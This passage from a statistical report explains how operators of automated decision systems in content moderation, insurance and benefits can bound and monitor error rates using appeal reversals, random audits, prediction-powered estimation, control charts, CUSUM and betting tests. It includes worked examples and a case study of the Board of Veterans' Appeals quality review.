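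The same reasoning applies to cohorts whose reversals are still coming in. The number of reversals by the third week can't exceed the eventual total, so it can't exceed the number of wrong removals either. A platform can therefore check the count every day. Repeated checks raise the chance of a false alarm in an ordinary statistical test, but not here, because this bound doesn't depend on sampling.

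Some reversals won't be genuine, because of new evidence, goodwill or a reviewer's mistake. Agarwal and colleagues write ε for their share of all reversals, which gives a weaker bound:

F ≥ (1 − ε) × R

### Testing a declared error target

The bound becomes a test once the platform has declared the largest share of removals that may be wrong, b. The platform missed its target if

(1 − ε) × R ÷ D > b

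In the paper's illustration, a platform makes one million removals, reverses 47,000 of them and has a target of at most 3% wrong. If every reversal corrected a wrong removal, at least 4.7% of the removals were wrong. The target allows 30,000 wrong removals, so the reversals prove that the platform missed its target unless at least 17,000 of them (36.2%) did not correct a wrong removal.

Agarwal and colleagues recommend publishing the break-even share so that readers can judge whether ε could plausibly be that high. They expect the break-even share will usually be high enough for a platform to act without measuring ε. This may be true of content moderation, where most of the evidence is the post itself, but it's a risky assumption for benefits or insurance. In the monitored appeals, about four-fifths of the decisions that Northern Ireland's tribunals changed had been correct when officials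 made them, far above 36.2%.

The invented insurer's Rule B (medical need) shows how the test can mislead. Reviewers reversed 120 of 2,000 refusals, or 6%, which is double the 3% target. The target allowed 60 wrong refusals, so the break-even share is 50%, meaning that more than half of the reversals must be original errors to prove that the insurer missed the target. The reason codes identify only 48 as original errors, or 2.4% of refusals. Adding the 12 discretionary reversals brings the total to exactly 3.0%, so the insurer still can't conclude that it missed the target.

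The platform must set the accuracy target before it sees the results. The target must apply to this particular group of removals, not to a long-run average, and it must be independent of the appeals. If a platform defines accuracy as the share of removals that nobody overturned, the test compares the reversals with themselves. EU law requires platforms to report accuracy but doesn't require them to declare a target in advance.

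A bad miss can be detected early. A group that will end with 47,000 reversals passes 30,000 when about 64% of them have arrived, while a group that will end with 150,000 passes it when 20% have arrived.

### The matching bound for violations left up

Appeals against removals provide no information about violating posts that the system left up. Users report some of these posts, and the platform removes a post if it confirms the report. If the platform reviews the report using the same evidence, policy and standard as the original decision, each confirmed report identifies a violation that the system missed. By the same subset argument, the number of confirmed reports, C, can't exceed the number of missed violations.

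This sets a ceiling on recall, the share of all violating posts that the system removed. Agarwal and colleagues give an example with one million removals and 140,000 confirmed misses. Even if every removal was correct, recall can't exceed

1,000,000 ÷ (1,000,000 + 140,000) = 87.7%

The platform has therefore missed a 95% recall target, no matter how few users report posts. More reports could only lower the ceiling on recall. If all 47,000 reversals from the earlier illustration were genuine, at most 953,000 removals were correct, and the ceiling drops to 87.2%. As with appeals, the platform has to exclude from C any reports that it confirmed on new evidence or by mistake.

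This bound is easier to get wrong than the one for removals, because the count of removals has to include every system that takes down violating posts of that kind. Suppose a second system had removed another two million violating posts, and the platform left them out of the count. The correct ceiling would be 3,000,000 ÷ 3,140,000, or 95.5%, so the figures would no longer show a breach of the 95% target.

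Insurance and benefits have no close equivalent to a user's report. A claimant whom the system wrongly approves has no reason to complain, so appeals reveal wrong refusals but almost never wrong approvals.

### Comparing reversals with an audit

A platform without a declared target might compare its reversals with an audit. Reviewers would re-decide a random sample of removals and calculate an upper confidence limit, which the true number of wrong removals should exceed at most 2.5% of the time. The platform would then set an alarm for when genuine reversals exceed that limit. Agarwal and colleagues built this check first and found that it can't detect poor moderation.

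Genuine reversals can't outnumber wrong removals. If genuine reversals exceed the audit's limit, the true number of wrong removals must exceed it too, so the limit was too low. A valid limit is too low at most 2.5% of the time, so the alarm goes off no more often than that, whether 1% or 30% of removals are wrong.

Suppose a platform makes one million removals per quarter. In the first quarter, the audit estimates that 2% of removals were wrong, with an upper limit of 2.8%, or 28,000 removals. The platform reverses 15,000. In the second quarter, the system gets much worse. The audit estimates that 6% were wrong, with an upper limit of 7.2%, or 72,000 removals, and the platform reverses 45,000. The alarm stays off in both quarters because the upper limit rises with the errors and reversals stay below it. Unless a third or more of the reversals are not genuine, a fixed 3% target would expose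 the problem in the second quarter, when reversals alone come to 4.5% of removals.

The comparison can still help detect measurement errors. If the platform had reversed 45,000 removals in the first quarter, against a limit of 28,000, then the audit, the reversal log or one of the assumptions would almost certainly have been wrong. Most likely, the two sets of records would cover different removals. For example, the log might mix successful appeals with posts that the platform restored in bulk after withdrawing a faulty classifier.

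### Reversals that don't correct an error

According to Connole, the health insurers' association AHIP complained that the inspector general's 2026 reports ignore a common reason for reversals, which is that a provider's office sends information on appeal that was missing from the first request. This is a fair objection to the lower bound of 17.1% for nursing facilities, because the figures don't include the reasons for reversals. The logic of the bound still holds, because these reversals belong in ε.

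When an insurer reverses a refusal after receiving new documents, the refusal may still have been wrong when it was made. The 2022 audit describes a cancer patient whose insurer refused a CT scan and reversed itself five weeks later, after the provider had appealed and sent more information. Physicians who reviewed the file for the HHS Office of Inspector General found that the original request had already contained enough to justify the scan. Yaver proposes requiring insurers to explain each reversal, but this would help only if they also had to state whether the original file was sufficient.

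Reviewers may also be more generous than the policy requires. KFF suggests that insurers may prefer reversing a refusal to letting an independent reviewer decide the case, because losing there would hurt the plan's quality rating. The trade publication Becker's reports in *Feds shed light on Medicare Advantage post-acute care denials* that UnitedHealth overturned 99.7% of its appealed nursing-facility refusals. A rate that high could easily reflect a policy of conceding. But insurers overturned only 36% of appealed refusals for long-term care hospitals and 43% for rehabilitation, so a wish to avoid outside review can't explain the 95% by itself. Cost may partly explain the difference. In 2023 the average Medicare payment was $16,000 for a nursing-facility stay, compared with $24,000 for rehabilitation and $43,000 for a long-term hospital stay, so conceding nursing care was cheaper.

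If a platform deliberately restores posts whenever its reviewers are in doubt, the test doesn't apply, because the appeal standard differs from the original one. If reviewers are generous less systematically, Agarwal and colleagues suggest re-deciding a sample of successful appeals under the original standard, with reviewers who don't know the outcome. The sample has to match the group being tested, because even if 10% of reversals across a whole platform are too generous, the share for one policy or language could be 40%.

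### Errors that no reversal reveals

If the system and the reviewer misread a policy the same way, the reviewer upholds the mistake. The reversal count stays low, so it is still a valid lower bound on wrong decisions but a nearly useless one. An audit by people with the same training may miss the error too. Agarwal and colleagues accept this objection and suggest more varied reviewers and deliberately difficult test cases, which they expect to reduce the problem but not remove it.

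The policy itself can also be at fault. One insurer in the 2022 audit refused a walker to a 76-year-old with post-polio syndrome because its criteria allowed only one walking aid every five years, and the patient had already received a cane. Medicare's coverage rule has no such limit, and the physicians judged the walker necessary. A reviewer who applied the insurer's criteria would have upheld the refusal, and the refusal would not count as an error under the Meta paper's definition. Reviewers from outside the insurer identified the error because they worked from Medicare's rules.

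When few people appeal, a test that finds no breach is also weak evidence of good decisions. According to KFF, people appealed only 1.6% of refusals at Kaiser Foundation Health Plan in 2024, and Kaiser overturned 51.0% of those, or about 0.8% of all its refusals. Even if every appeal had succeeded, Kaiser would have reversed only 1.6% of its refusals, so a test against a 3% target couldn't have found a breach, however many refusals were wrong.

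Agarwal and colleagues therefore want operators to report one of three results: a finding, no finding, or uninformative. A result is uninformative when the test had no realistic chance of detecting a breach, and the operator has to set the threshold for this before seeing the data. If only 2% of a group's removals are open to appeal, for example, the test can't detect a breach of a 3% target, because reversals can't exceed 2%. An operator could also avoid a finding by granting fewer appeals, which would lower the reversal count without correcting any wrong decisions.

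## Auditing a random sample of decisions, including those nobody appealed

To find wrong decisions that nobody appealed, an operator has to audit the system's decisions. It draws a random sample from all of them, and qualified reviewers decide each case again. Because the sample is random, the share that reviewers find wrong estimates the error rate for all decisions, whether or not anyone appealed. The operator should audit approvals as well as refusals, since parties almost never contest a wrong approval.

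### How many decisions to audit

The sample size depends on the error rate the operator expects, p, and the margin of error it will accept, e. At 95% confidence:

n = 1.96² × p × (1 − p) ÷ e²

Estimating a 5% error rate to within one percentage point therefore takes

3.8416 × 0.05 × 0.95 ÷ 0.01² ≈ 1,825 cases

The number of cases needed rises quickly as the margin of error shrinks. A margin of two points takes about 460 cases, and a margin of half a point takes about 7,300. The margin also changes if the operator guesses the error rate wrong. With a true rate of 10%, 1,825 cases give a margin of 1.4 points.

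The formula assumes an unlimited number of decisions. The invented insurer refused only 10,000 requests in the quarter, so about 1,544 cases would be enough to estimate how many of those refusals were wrong. To compare that quarter with the next, the insurer needs to estimate how often the system's refusals are wrong in general, which still takes all 1,825 cases.

The one-point margin applies only to the overall rate. A simple random sample of 1,825 refusals would include about 365 under Rule B (medical need), and if 12% of those were wrong, the margin for Rule B would be 3.3 points.

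### Sampling some decisions more heavily

The insurer can get a better estimate for Rule B by dividing the refusals into groups and drawing a separate random sample from each. Ho, Marcus and Ray recommend this method, stratified sampling, in a 2021 draft report for the Administrative Conference of the United States, because a simple random sample can use up reviewers' time on cases that are rarely wrong. Here the insurer oversamples Rule B and refusals with low confidence scores:

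| Group | Refusals | Audited | Found wrong | Refusals per audited case | Estimated wrong refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule A, high confidence | 7,000 | 700 | 14 | 10 | 140 |
| Rule A, low confidence | 1,000 | 400 | 40 | 2.5 | 100 |
| Rule B, high confidence | 1,500 | 400 | 32 | 3.75 | 120 |
| Rule B, low confidence | 500 | 325 | 78 | 1.54 | 120 |
| All | 10,000 | 1,825 | 164 | | 480 |

Reviewers found 164 of the 1,825 audited refusals wrong, or 9.0%. That overstates the error rate for all refusals because the insurer chose to audit a larger share of the doubtful cases. To correct for this, the insurer multiplies the errors in each group by the number of refusals each audited case represents, which gives an estimated 480 wrong refusals, or 4.8% of the total. The margin of error for Rule B falls from 3.3 to 2.3 points, and the overall margin is still just under one point.

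According to the reason codes, 80 of the insurer's reversals were due to errors in the original decisions. If the audit is right, appeals corrected only a sixth of the wrong refusals.

The insurer has to save each case's chance of selection, because it needs that figure to calculate the weights. It also has to sample every group, including the one where it expects no errors, since systems can be confident and wrong. If it sampled a group very thinly, auditing only one in 500 high-confidence refusals, for example, a single error in the sample would add 500 errors to the estimate.

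### What reviewers should see

Reviewers need the file and the wording of the rule as they stood on the day of the decision. They shouldn't see the outcome, the confidence score or any later appeal, because a reviewer who knows the system refused a request may look for reasons to agree. If a batch contained only refusals, reviewers would know the outcome anyway, so the operator should mix in approvals.

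As the draft report points out, a system can also reach the right result for a bad reason, and the same reasoning may produce a wrong result in a later case. After reviewers record their own decision, the operator can show them the system's reasons and ask whether the cited rule supports the outcome.

Ho, Marcus and Ray want reviewers who are experienced, respected by their peers and independent in their judgment. These qualities can be hard to combine, because staff from the division that makes the decisions know the work best but may hesitate to fault it. Outsiders are more independent but know less about the work.

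### How reviewer disagreement limits an audit

Reviewers make mistakes too. Suppose 5% of refusals are wrong, and a reviewer overlooks a fifth of the wrong ones and mistakenly faults 3% of the correct ones. The audit would then report an error rate of

0.05 × 0.80 + 0.95 × 0.03 = 6.85%

A larger sample wouldn't bring this figure any closer to 5%. Even if the system never made a mistake, the audit would report 3%.

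To measure how reliable reviewers are, the operator has two of them decide the same cases without consulting each other. If both made mistakes at these rates, independently of each other, 1,000 refusals would come out roughly like this:

| | Refusals |
|---|---|
| Both say the refusal was wrong | 33 |
| Only one says it was wrong | 71 |
| Both say it was right | 896 |

The reviewers agree on 929 cases, or 93%. This sounds good, but two people who each marked 6.85% of refusals as wrong at random would agree on 87%. Cohen's kappa, a common measure of reliability, allows for chance agreement. It is 0 when reviewers agree no more often than chance and 1 when they always agree:

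(0.929 − 0.872) ÷ (1 − 0.872) ≈ 0.44

Put more simply, when one reviewer says a refusal was wrong, the other agrees only about half the time.

Reviewers' mistakes distort comparisons over time the most. If the true error rate rose from 5% to 6%, the rate measured by the audit would rise by 0.77 percentage points. But if the true rate stayed at 5% and reviewers began to wrongly mark 4% of correct refusals as errors instead of 3%, the measured rate would rise by 0.95 points. An operator that saw a one-point increase couldn't tell which had happened, however many cases it audited.

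A third reviewer can remove some mistakes by settling disagreements. To check whether the reviewers' standard has changed, the operator can slip some old cases into each batch and see whether they get the same answers as before. This is worth doing even if the instructions haven't changed, because the draft report warns that pressure to report high accuracy can make reviewers more lenient. Neither method will expose a misreading that all the reviewers share.

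### The Board of Veterans' Appeals

An audit can produce reassuring figures without improving decisions, as happened at the US Board of Veterans' Appeals. The Board hears appeals from veterans whom the Department of Veterans Affairs has refused disability compensation or other benefits. Veterans who lose there can go to the Court of Appeals for Veterans Claims. For nearly 15 years, the Board randomly selected 5 to 10% of its judges' draft opinions for review by a team of full-time attorneys. When the attorneys found a legal error, they sent the judge a memo so that the judge could correct the draft before the Board issued it.

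Drafts were selected for review at random, which created a natural experiment in which reviewed and unreviewed drafts should have differed only by chance. *Quality Review of Mass Adjudication* (Ho, Handan-Nader and colleagues, 2019) compared the two groups using records of nearly 600,000 cases from 2003 to 2016. Review had no appreciable effect on appeals or remands or, in the working-paper version, on reversals. The small share of drafts reviewed can't explain this result, because the study compared reviewed decisions directly with unreviewed ones.

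*When the VA misrepresents performance, veterans suffer*, by Ho and Marcus (Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research), gives more detail. In the same decisions, the attorneys found defective reasoning at one-sixth the court's rate. When veterans appealed decisions that the attorneys had judged free of error, the court reversed or remanded three-quarters of them.

The study attributes this to the program's two conflicting goals. The program was supposed to correct errors, but it also produced the accuracy rate that the Board reported to Congress, usually between 91% and 95%. Every error the attorneys recorded lowered that rate. The study concludes from internal records that the program was probably ineffective by design. David Ames, who co-wrote the study, had headed the Board's quality review office, according to SIEPR's *New research finds flaws in veterans claims system*.

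An operator can reduce this conflict by having one team measure the error rate that another team is judged on. It can also repeat the study's comparison. If refusals that passed the audit are later reversed for original error as often as unaudited refusals, the audit's standard is probably too lenient.

The Board still audits its drafts. In *VA Disability Benefits*, Curda (2023) testified to Congress for the US Government Accountability Office (GAO) that the Board was reviewing about 137 cases a month under its older appeals process and 164 under its newer one. Those samples were large enough to estimate each monthly accuracy rate to within five percentage points. In fiscal year 2022, the attorneys found errors in 144 of 1,779 drafts under the newer process, an accuracy rate of 91.9%, just short of the Board's 92% target.

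The attorneys counted only errors that they considered "undebatable". The court was sending back about 80% of the Board decisions that veterans appealed, most often because the Board hadn't explained its findings adequately. This conflicts less with the attorneys' figure than it seems to, because the Board told GAO that veterans appeal fewer than 8% of its decisions, so the court was sending back at most about 6% of all decisions. The Board also objected that most remands come from agreements between the parties and often have no bearing on the quality of its decision. The earlier study's comparison of the same decisions is better evidence than the court's remand rate that the attorneys were lenient.

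GAO also found more basic failures. One official calculated the accuracy rate, and nobody checked it. The Board had lost the original data for two of the four years GAO examined. It also didn't know whether judges corrected the errors identified in the memos before the decisions went out, so some of the program's findings may have had no effect.

The Board has since responded to some of this. According to GAO's *VA Disability Benefits* (2023) page, the Board reports that more than one official now works on the calculation and that judges must state in writing whether they will address an error. GAO's updates, the latest from October 2024, list all four of its recommendations as open.

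### Audits of denied unemployment claims

The U.S. Department of Labor's *1205-0245 Supporting Statement Part B* describes how US states audit denied unemployment claims under a federal program. Every week, each state draws random samples from three lists: monetary denials (the worker hadn't earned enough), separation denials (for reasons such as quitting without good cause) and nonseparation denials (for reasons such as not looking for a job). Each state audits at least 150 denials of each type a year.

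The investigators contact claimants and employers as well as reading the file, so they can find errors that don't show in the file. For example, if an employer didn't report some of a worker's wages, the file may support denying benefits that the worker was entitled to. The audit counts such a denial as improper, so its error rates aren't directly comparable with those of an audit that only reviews files.

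*Workers Denied* (O'Rourke, 2025), a brief for the National Employment Law Project, reports that 17.68% of monetary denials nationwide were improper in 2020, 8.54% in 2022 and 11.26% in 2023, with no data for 2021. The U.S. Department of Labor's *Unemployment Insurance Performance Management* page lists state tables for 2024.

An operator has to define "wrong" before it starts an audit. In 2023, for example, 97.45% of California's monetary denials contained an error, but only 25.58% were improper. Most of the errors were in a procedure for checking a second period of earnings, in cases where the worker wouldn't have qualified anyway.

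Combining the program's results across states also requires weighting each state by its number of denials. California audited 134 monetary denials to represent 157,362, while Georgia audited 146 to represent 14,267. Georgia's rate of improper denials was 34.81%. The correct combined rate for the two states is about 26%, but weighting them by the number of audited cases would give about 30%.

A sample of 128 monetary denials is too small to detect modest changes within a state. In a specimen report from the U.S. Department of Labor, for a placeholder "State ZZ", a sample of that size gives an improper denial rate of 11.55%, plus or minus 5.95 percentage points. The national sample of 7,469 is large enough to show where errors are concentrated. In one group, the agency had recalculated the worker's earnings without considering the second period, and 56% of those denials were improper. This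 group made up 7% of monetary denials but more than a third of the improper ones, so it would be worth oversampling.

### Prediction-powered estimation

Human review is the expensive part of an audit. Prediction-powered estimation makes a small human sample more precise by adding a model's judgments about all the other cases. The insurer could use it as follows:

1. A second model reads all 10,000 refusals and flags those it considers wrong.
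2. Human reviewers decide a random sample of 500.
3. The insurer compares the model's flags with the human decisions in that sample.
4. It uses the comparison to correct for the model's bias.

Suppose the humans find 29 of the 500 refusals wrong (5.8%), while the model flags 46 of the same 500 (9.2%). The model's rate is 3.4 points too high. It flags 8.0% of the other 9,500 refusals, and subtracting 3.4 points gives an estimated error rate of 4.6%.

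This calculation relies fully on the model. Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, use a version with an adjustable weight, w, which amounts to

estimate = H + w × (M_rest − M_sample)

H is the share that humans found wrong, and the two M terms are the shares that the model flagged in the rest of the cases and in the human sample. The model has no influence when w = 0, and when w = 1 the estimate is 5.8% + (8.0% − 9.2%), or 4.6% as before. The estimate is unbiased for any w fixed in advance, even if the model is poor, as long as the human sample is random and the human decisions are right.

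A badly chosen weight can still make the estimate less precise. If n is the number of human-reviewed cases and N the number of others, the best weight is

w = covariance of human and model judgments ÷ [(1 + n/N) × variance of model judgments]

With that weight, the variance of the estimate is the variance from the human sample alone multiplied by

1 − r² × N ÷ (n + N)

where r is the correlation between the human and model judgments. The method beats the human sample alone whenever r isn't zero, but the gain is small unless r is fairly high.

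Say the model flagged 22 of the 29 refusals that humans found wrong, plus 24 that humans found right. It agreed with the humans on 469 of 500 cases, or 94%, but r is only 0.57. The best weight is 0.44, and the results are:

| Method | Estimate | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| Human sample alone (w = 0) | 5.8% | 2.0 points |
| Best weight (w = 0.44) | 5.3% | 1.7 points |
| Full weight (w = 1) | 4.6% | 2.2 points |

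With the best weight on the model, 500 human reviews give an estimate as precise as about 725 reviews would without it. With full weight, the estimate would be less precise than if the insurer had ignored the model. If r were 0.9, the same 500 reviews would be equivalent to about 2,170.

Zhang and colleagues calculate the weight from earlier data, because using the same cases for both the weight and the estimate could bias the estimate. The method uses the human decisions as its standard, so it can't correct reviewers' mistakes.

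### Monitoring with few human labels

Zhang and colleagues extend the method to continuous monitoring. At each step, their monitor receives one case with a true label and 15 without, and it updates its estimate of the average error rate so far. It raises an alarm when the lower confidence limit on that estimate exceeds the baseline error rate by more than a set tolerance, after allowing for uncertainty in the baseline. The limit on the chance of a false alarm covers the whole run, so checking often doesn't push that chance above the limit.

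In one experiment, the researchers monitored a language model that answered questions, and introduced harder questions at step 200. The average error rate passed the permitted level at step 280. The prediction-powered monitor raised its alarm about 220 steps later, a modest improvement on the roughly 250 steps taken by a monitor that used only the true labels. More accurate labelling models gave earlier alarms. The experiments generally allowed a 25% chance of a false alarm, which many operators would find too high.

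*The First-Order Value of Free Covariates in Budgeted Risk Monitoring* (Cao, 2026) considers how to spend a fixed labelling budget. Its monitor tracks incoming cases, which it can observe without spending any of the budget, and buys human labels intensively when the cases start to look different. Only the human labels can trigger an alarm, and the monitor doesn't use a model's labels to estimate the error rate.

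This avoids a delay that otherwise comes with a small budget. An operator that labels one decision in 100 may have to wait 99 decisions after a change before it sees the next label. Cao proves that any monitor that schedules its labels using only past labels has a worst-case delay of at least roughly

log A ÷ h + 1 ÷ b

A sets how strictly the monitor limits false alarms, h measures how far the new error rate is from the permitted one, and b is the share of decisions the operator labels in normal times. The first term is the time needed to collect evidence even if every decision has a label. The second is the wait for the next label, which Cao's monitor largely avoids when the harmful change also alters the incoming cases. In tests on two prediction tasks with US census data, the best monitor that used only past labels took 3.4 to 19.5 times as long as Cao's to detect such changes, and the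 gap widened as the labeling budget shrank.

Cao's monitor fails when errors increase but the cases look the same. In one such test, with a labeling budget of 0.2%, it missed the change in all 500 runs of 200,000 decisions each. A hybrid that also took some labels on a schedule based on past results missed it in 49 runs.

Harmless changes can also sharply increase the number of reviews. When Cao moved an income-prediction model from California to Washington, DC, the cases looked different but the error rate fell from 17.1% to 14.9%. The monitor still requested more than 99% of the labels, because its limit on requests applied only while the cases resembled those from California. After a similar change, an insurer that had planned for 100 human reviews per 10,000 decisions could need nearly 10,000.

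## Tracking reversal rates for each rule and setting alarms

An audit takes hundreds of human reviews, so few operators could run one for every rule every month. A rise in a rule's reversal rate is a good reason to audit that rule first, if the rise is larger than chance would explain.

### Small numbers

Appeals Centre Europe breaks its results down by policy area. These are four of the ten areas in which it reviewed content that platforms had removed, leaving out default decisions:

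| Policy area | Overturned | Rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restricted goods and services | 65 of 100 | 65% | 55% to 74% |
| Violence and crime | 12 of 20 | 60% | 39% to 78% |
| Adult nudity | 111 of 229 | 48% | 42% to 55% |
| Misinformation | 0 of 12 | 0% | 0% to 24% |

Platforms seem to do worse on violence than on nudity, but the difference could be due to chance. The rate for violence is 11.5 percentage points higher, with a margin of error of about 22 points, so the true rate could be anywhere from 11 points lower than the rate for nudity to 34 points higher.

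The last column gives Wilson intervals. For a rate p among n appeals, with z = 1.96, the two ends are

[p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] ÷ (1 + z²/n)

The more familiar margin of error, 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n), is unreliable for small groups. For misinformation it would be zero because the centre overturned none of the 12 removals, but 12 cases are too few to show that it never would.

Appeals Centre Europe overturned 80% of decisions to leave up suspected fraud, more than in any other area, but it similarly warns that this figure covers only 45 cases. The confidence interval runs from 66% to 89%, which includes the 75% reversal rate for decisions to leave up violent content.

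### Funnel plots and shrinkage

With many rules, it helps to show them all in a funnel plot, which *Benchmarking survival outcomes* (2021) describes as an alternative to league tables. Each rule is a dot, with its number of appeals on the horizontal axis and its reversal rate on the vertical axis. A horizontal line marks the overall average, and curves on either side mark the range that chance would normally produce. The curves draw closer together as the number of appeals grows, forming the funnel.

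*Outlier identification and monitoring of institutional or clinician performance* (Pavlou, Ambler and colleagues, 2023) uses two sets of limits for death rates in British heart surgery. A rate above the 95% limit is an "alert", which prompts the hospital to check whether its standards are slipping. A rate above the 99.8% limit is an "alarm", which may start a review.

The Appeals Centre's average reversal rate for removals is 52%. For an area with 100 cases, the 95% limits are 42% and 62%, and the 99.8% limits are 36% and 67%. Restricted goods, at 65%, therefore triggers an alert. Violence and nudity are within their 95% limits. Misinformation has the fewest cases but is outside both sets of limits, because the centre upheld all 12 removals. If the true reversal rate were 52%, that would happen only about once in 6,400 attempts. Chance alone would produce differences as large as those among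 the other nine areas about one time in ten.

An operator that has to rank its rules anyway can shrink each rate toward the average:

shrunk rate = (reversals + k × average) ÷ (appeals + k)

This is equivalent to adding k appeals, reversed at the average rate, to each rule's record. The more alike the rules are, the larger k should be. For the nine areas other than misinformation, a standard estimate puts k at about 80. The reversal rate then drops from 60% to 54% for violence and from 65% to 59% for restricted goods, and hardly changes for nudity. When hospitals truly differ, Pavlou and colleagues recommend statistical models that pull small hospitals' estimates toward the average in much the same way.

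Shrinkage can hide a real exception. The same formula would raise the reversal rate for misinformation from 0% to 45%, making the one area that clearly stands out look ordinary. It's safer to use shrunk rates for setting priorities and the funnel plot for finding outliers.

### Control charts

A funnel plot compares rules over one period. To follow one rule over time, the operator can use a control chart, which marks each period's reversal rate between two limits. *Using the Laney p' Control Chart for Monitoring COVID-19 Cases in Jordan* gives the usual formula:

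limits = p ± 3 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

Here p is the expected rate and n is the number of appeals in the period. The invented insurer expects reviewers to reverse 20% of 800 appeals a quarter under Rule A (missing documents), so its limits are

20% ± 3 × √(0.2 × 0.8 ÷ 800) = 15.8% to 24.2%

If nothing changes, a quarter will fall outside these limits about once in 370 quarters.

With only 20 appeals a quarter, the upper limit rises to 46.8% and the lower limit drops below zero, so the chart could never signal a fall. It would signal a rise only if reviewers reversed at least 10 of the 20. If the true rate doubled to 40%, that would happen in only about one quarter in four.

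Small changes are hard to catch even with plenty of appeals. If Rule A's rate rose from 20% to 22%, each quarter would have about a 7% chance of crossing the limit, so the insurer would wait nearly four years on average for an alarm. *Multi-stream Quickest Change Detection* (Halme and Koivunen, 2026) explains that the chart uses only the current period's data, so several slightly high quarters in a row don't make an alarm more likely.

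### Cumulative sums

A cumulative sum (CUSUM) chart adds up evidence from successive cases. *SUrvival Control Chart EStimation Software in R* (2023) describes how hospitals use it to monitor outcomes one patient at a time. An operator can use it the same way to monitor reversals, updating the chart after each appeal.

The insurer first chooses the increase it wants to detect, say from 20% to 30%. A reversal is more likely if the rate is 30%, and an upheld decision is more likely if it is 20%. The score for each ruling is the logarithm of how much more likely:

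- reversed: ln(0.30 ÷ 0.20) = +0.405
- upheld: ln(0.70 ÷ 0.80) = −0.134

The chart starts at zero and adds the score for each ruling as it arrives. Whenever the sum would fall below zero, it goes back to zero.

| Ruling | Result | Sum |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Upheld | 0 (instead of −0.134) |
| 2 | Reversed | 0.405 |
| 3 | Upheld | 0.271 |
| 4 | Reversed | 0.676 |
| 5 | Reversed | 1.081 |
| 6 | Upheld | 0.947 |

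At a reversal rate of 20%, the sum falls by about 0.026 per appeal on average and keeps returning to zero. At 30%, it rises by about 0.028 per appeal. The break-even rate is about 24.8%, so an insurer that wants to catch a rise to 24% should calculate the scores for a smaller increase.

The alarm goes off when the sum passes a threshold, b. Halme and Koivunen show that, while nothing has changed, false alarms come at least e^b appeals apart on average. To average at least 10,000 appeals between false alarms, the insurer could set b = ln(10,000), or about 9.2.

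The guarantee is far too cautious for this chart. At a threshold of 9.2, the average gap between false alarms would be closer to half a million appeals. A threshold of about 5.4 is enough for an average gap of 10,000 appeals, or roughly one false alarm every three years, since Rule A gets 3,200 appeals a year. If the reversal rate rose to 30%, the chart would take about 160 appeals, or 18 days' worth, to raise an alarm at the lower threshold, and about 300 at 9.2.

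The cumulative sum's advantage over the quarterly chart is clearest for rules with few appeals. If a rule has 20 appeals a quarter and its reversal rate rises from 20% to 30%, the quarterly chart would take about 21 quarters on average to signal the change. The cumulative sum would take eight, with slightly fewer false alarms.

Operators set the threshold by simulation. *Sequential Monitoring of a Bernoulli Sequence when the Pre-change Parameter is Unknown* (2012) points out that they can't hit a target false-alarm rate exactly, because the sum moves in fixed steps. *CGR-CUSUM* (2022) sets thresholds so that about 10% of hospitals with normal outcomes have a false alarm within six years. The threshold rises from 2.62 for hospitals with the fewest patients to 4.72 for those with the most, since more patients mean more chances for a false alarm.

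A wrong starting rate causes more problems than a slightly wrong threshold. If Rule A's normal rate were really 22%, false alarms would come about every 2,300 appeals instead of every 10,000. An estimate of 20% from 200 past appeals has a margin of error of 5.5 percentage points, so a new rule needs a longer history before its alarms are reliable.

The insurer should run a second chart to detect a fall in the reversal rate. For a fall to 10%, it would add 0.118 for each upheld decision and subtract 0.693 for each reversal. A fall may be good news, or it may mean that reviewers have begun to approve whatever the system decided.

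The operator also has to choose what the chart does after an alarm. *Non-Restarting CUSUM charts and Control of the False Discovery Rate* (2012) compares three designs on simulated data with a problem between times 20 and 60. All three first signalled at time 33. A chart that restarted from zero after each alarm signalled again at times 37, 49 and 56. A chart that didn't restart and had no cap on its sum kept signalling until time 86, long after the problem had ended. With a cap, the signal stopped at time 66. The capped version seems the most useful for a dashboard, because it shows that a problem is continuing and, fairly soon, that it has stopped.

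### Tests that stay valid however often one looks

An ordinary test at the 5% level has a 5% chance of a false alarm only if the analyst runs it once, on a date chosen in advance. If the analyst skips the charts and tests every week whether this year's reversal rate differs from 20%, the chance of at least one false alarm over 50 looks at the accumulating data is about 32%.

Tests based on betting avoid this. The insurer starts with an imaginary stake of 1 and bets that the reversal rate has risen to 30%. Each reversal multiplies the stake by 1.5 (30% ÷ 20%), and each upheld decision multiplies it by 0.875 (70% ÷ 80%). If the rate is still 20%, the average multiplier is

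0.2 × 1.5 + 0.8 × 0.875 = 1

The bet is fair, so the insurer can't expect to gain. By Ville's inequality, the stake has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching 20. The insurer can therefore check after every ruling and raise an alarm if the stake reaches 20, with at most a 5% chance of a false alarm however long it keeps checking. *E-valuator* (Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues, 2026) builds on the same idea to stop AI agents partway through tasks they are likely to fail.

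The insurer doesn't need to know beforehand how large the rise will be. In *Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting*, Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues (2026) adjust the monitor's bet at every step, using only the data collected so far. They tested this on notes that an AI system had drafted for doctors before and after a known model update. The monitors with adaptive bets detected the change sooner than those with a fixed bet.

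The betting test can be checked at any time, but this makes it slower to detect a change. When the reversal rate rises from 20% to 30%, an ordinary test planned for exactly 109 appeals detects the rise 80% of the time, while the betting test would have raised an alarm by then in nearly two-thirds of cases.

Detection takes much longer when the change comes late. While the rate stays at 20%, the stake shrinks, and after 800 appeals it is typically around a billionth of its original size. If the rate then rose to 30%, the insurer would need about 730 appeals just to win back its original stake. Dandapanthula and Ramdas (2025), in *Multiple testing in multi-stream sequential change detection*, describe how to reduce this delay by dividing the stake in advance among all the possible starting points, with smaller shares for later ones. With the shares they suggest, detecting a change that comes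 after 800 appeals would take about 580 further appeals.

The cumulative sum needs only about 160 because it effectively starts a new bet whenever it returns to zero, but it is certain to raise a false alarm eventually. It is still usually the better choice for routine monitoring. The betting test suits a single question with a clear starting date, such as whether the model version released on 1 March has raised the reversal rate.

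### Appeals that arrive months late

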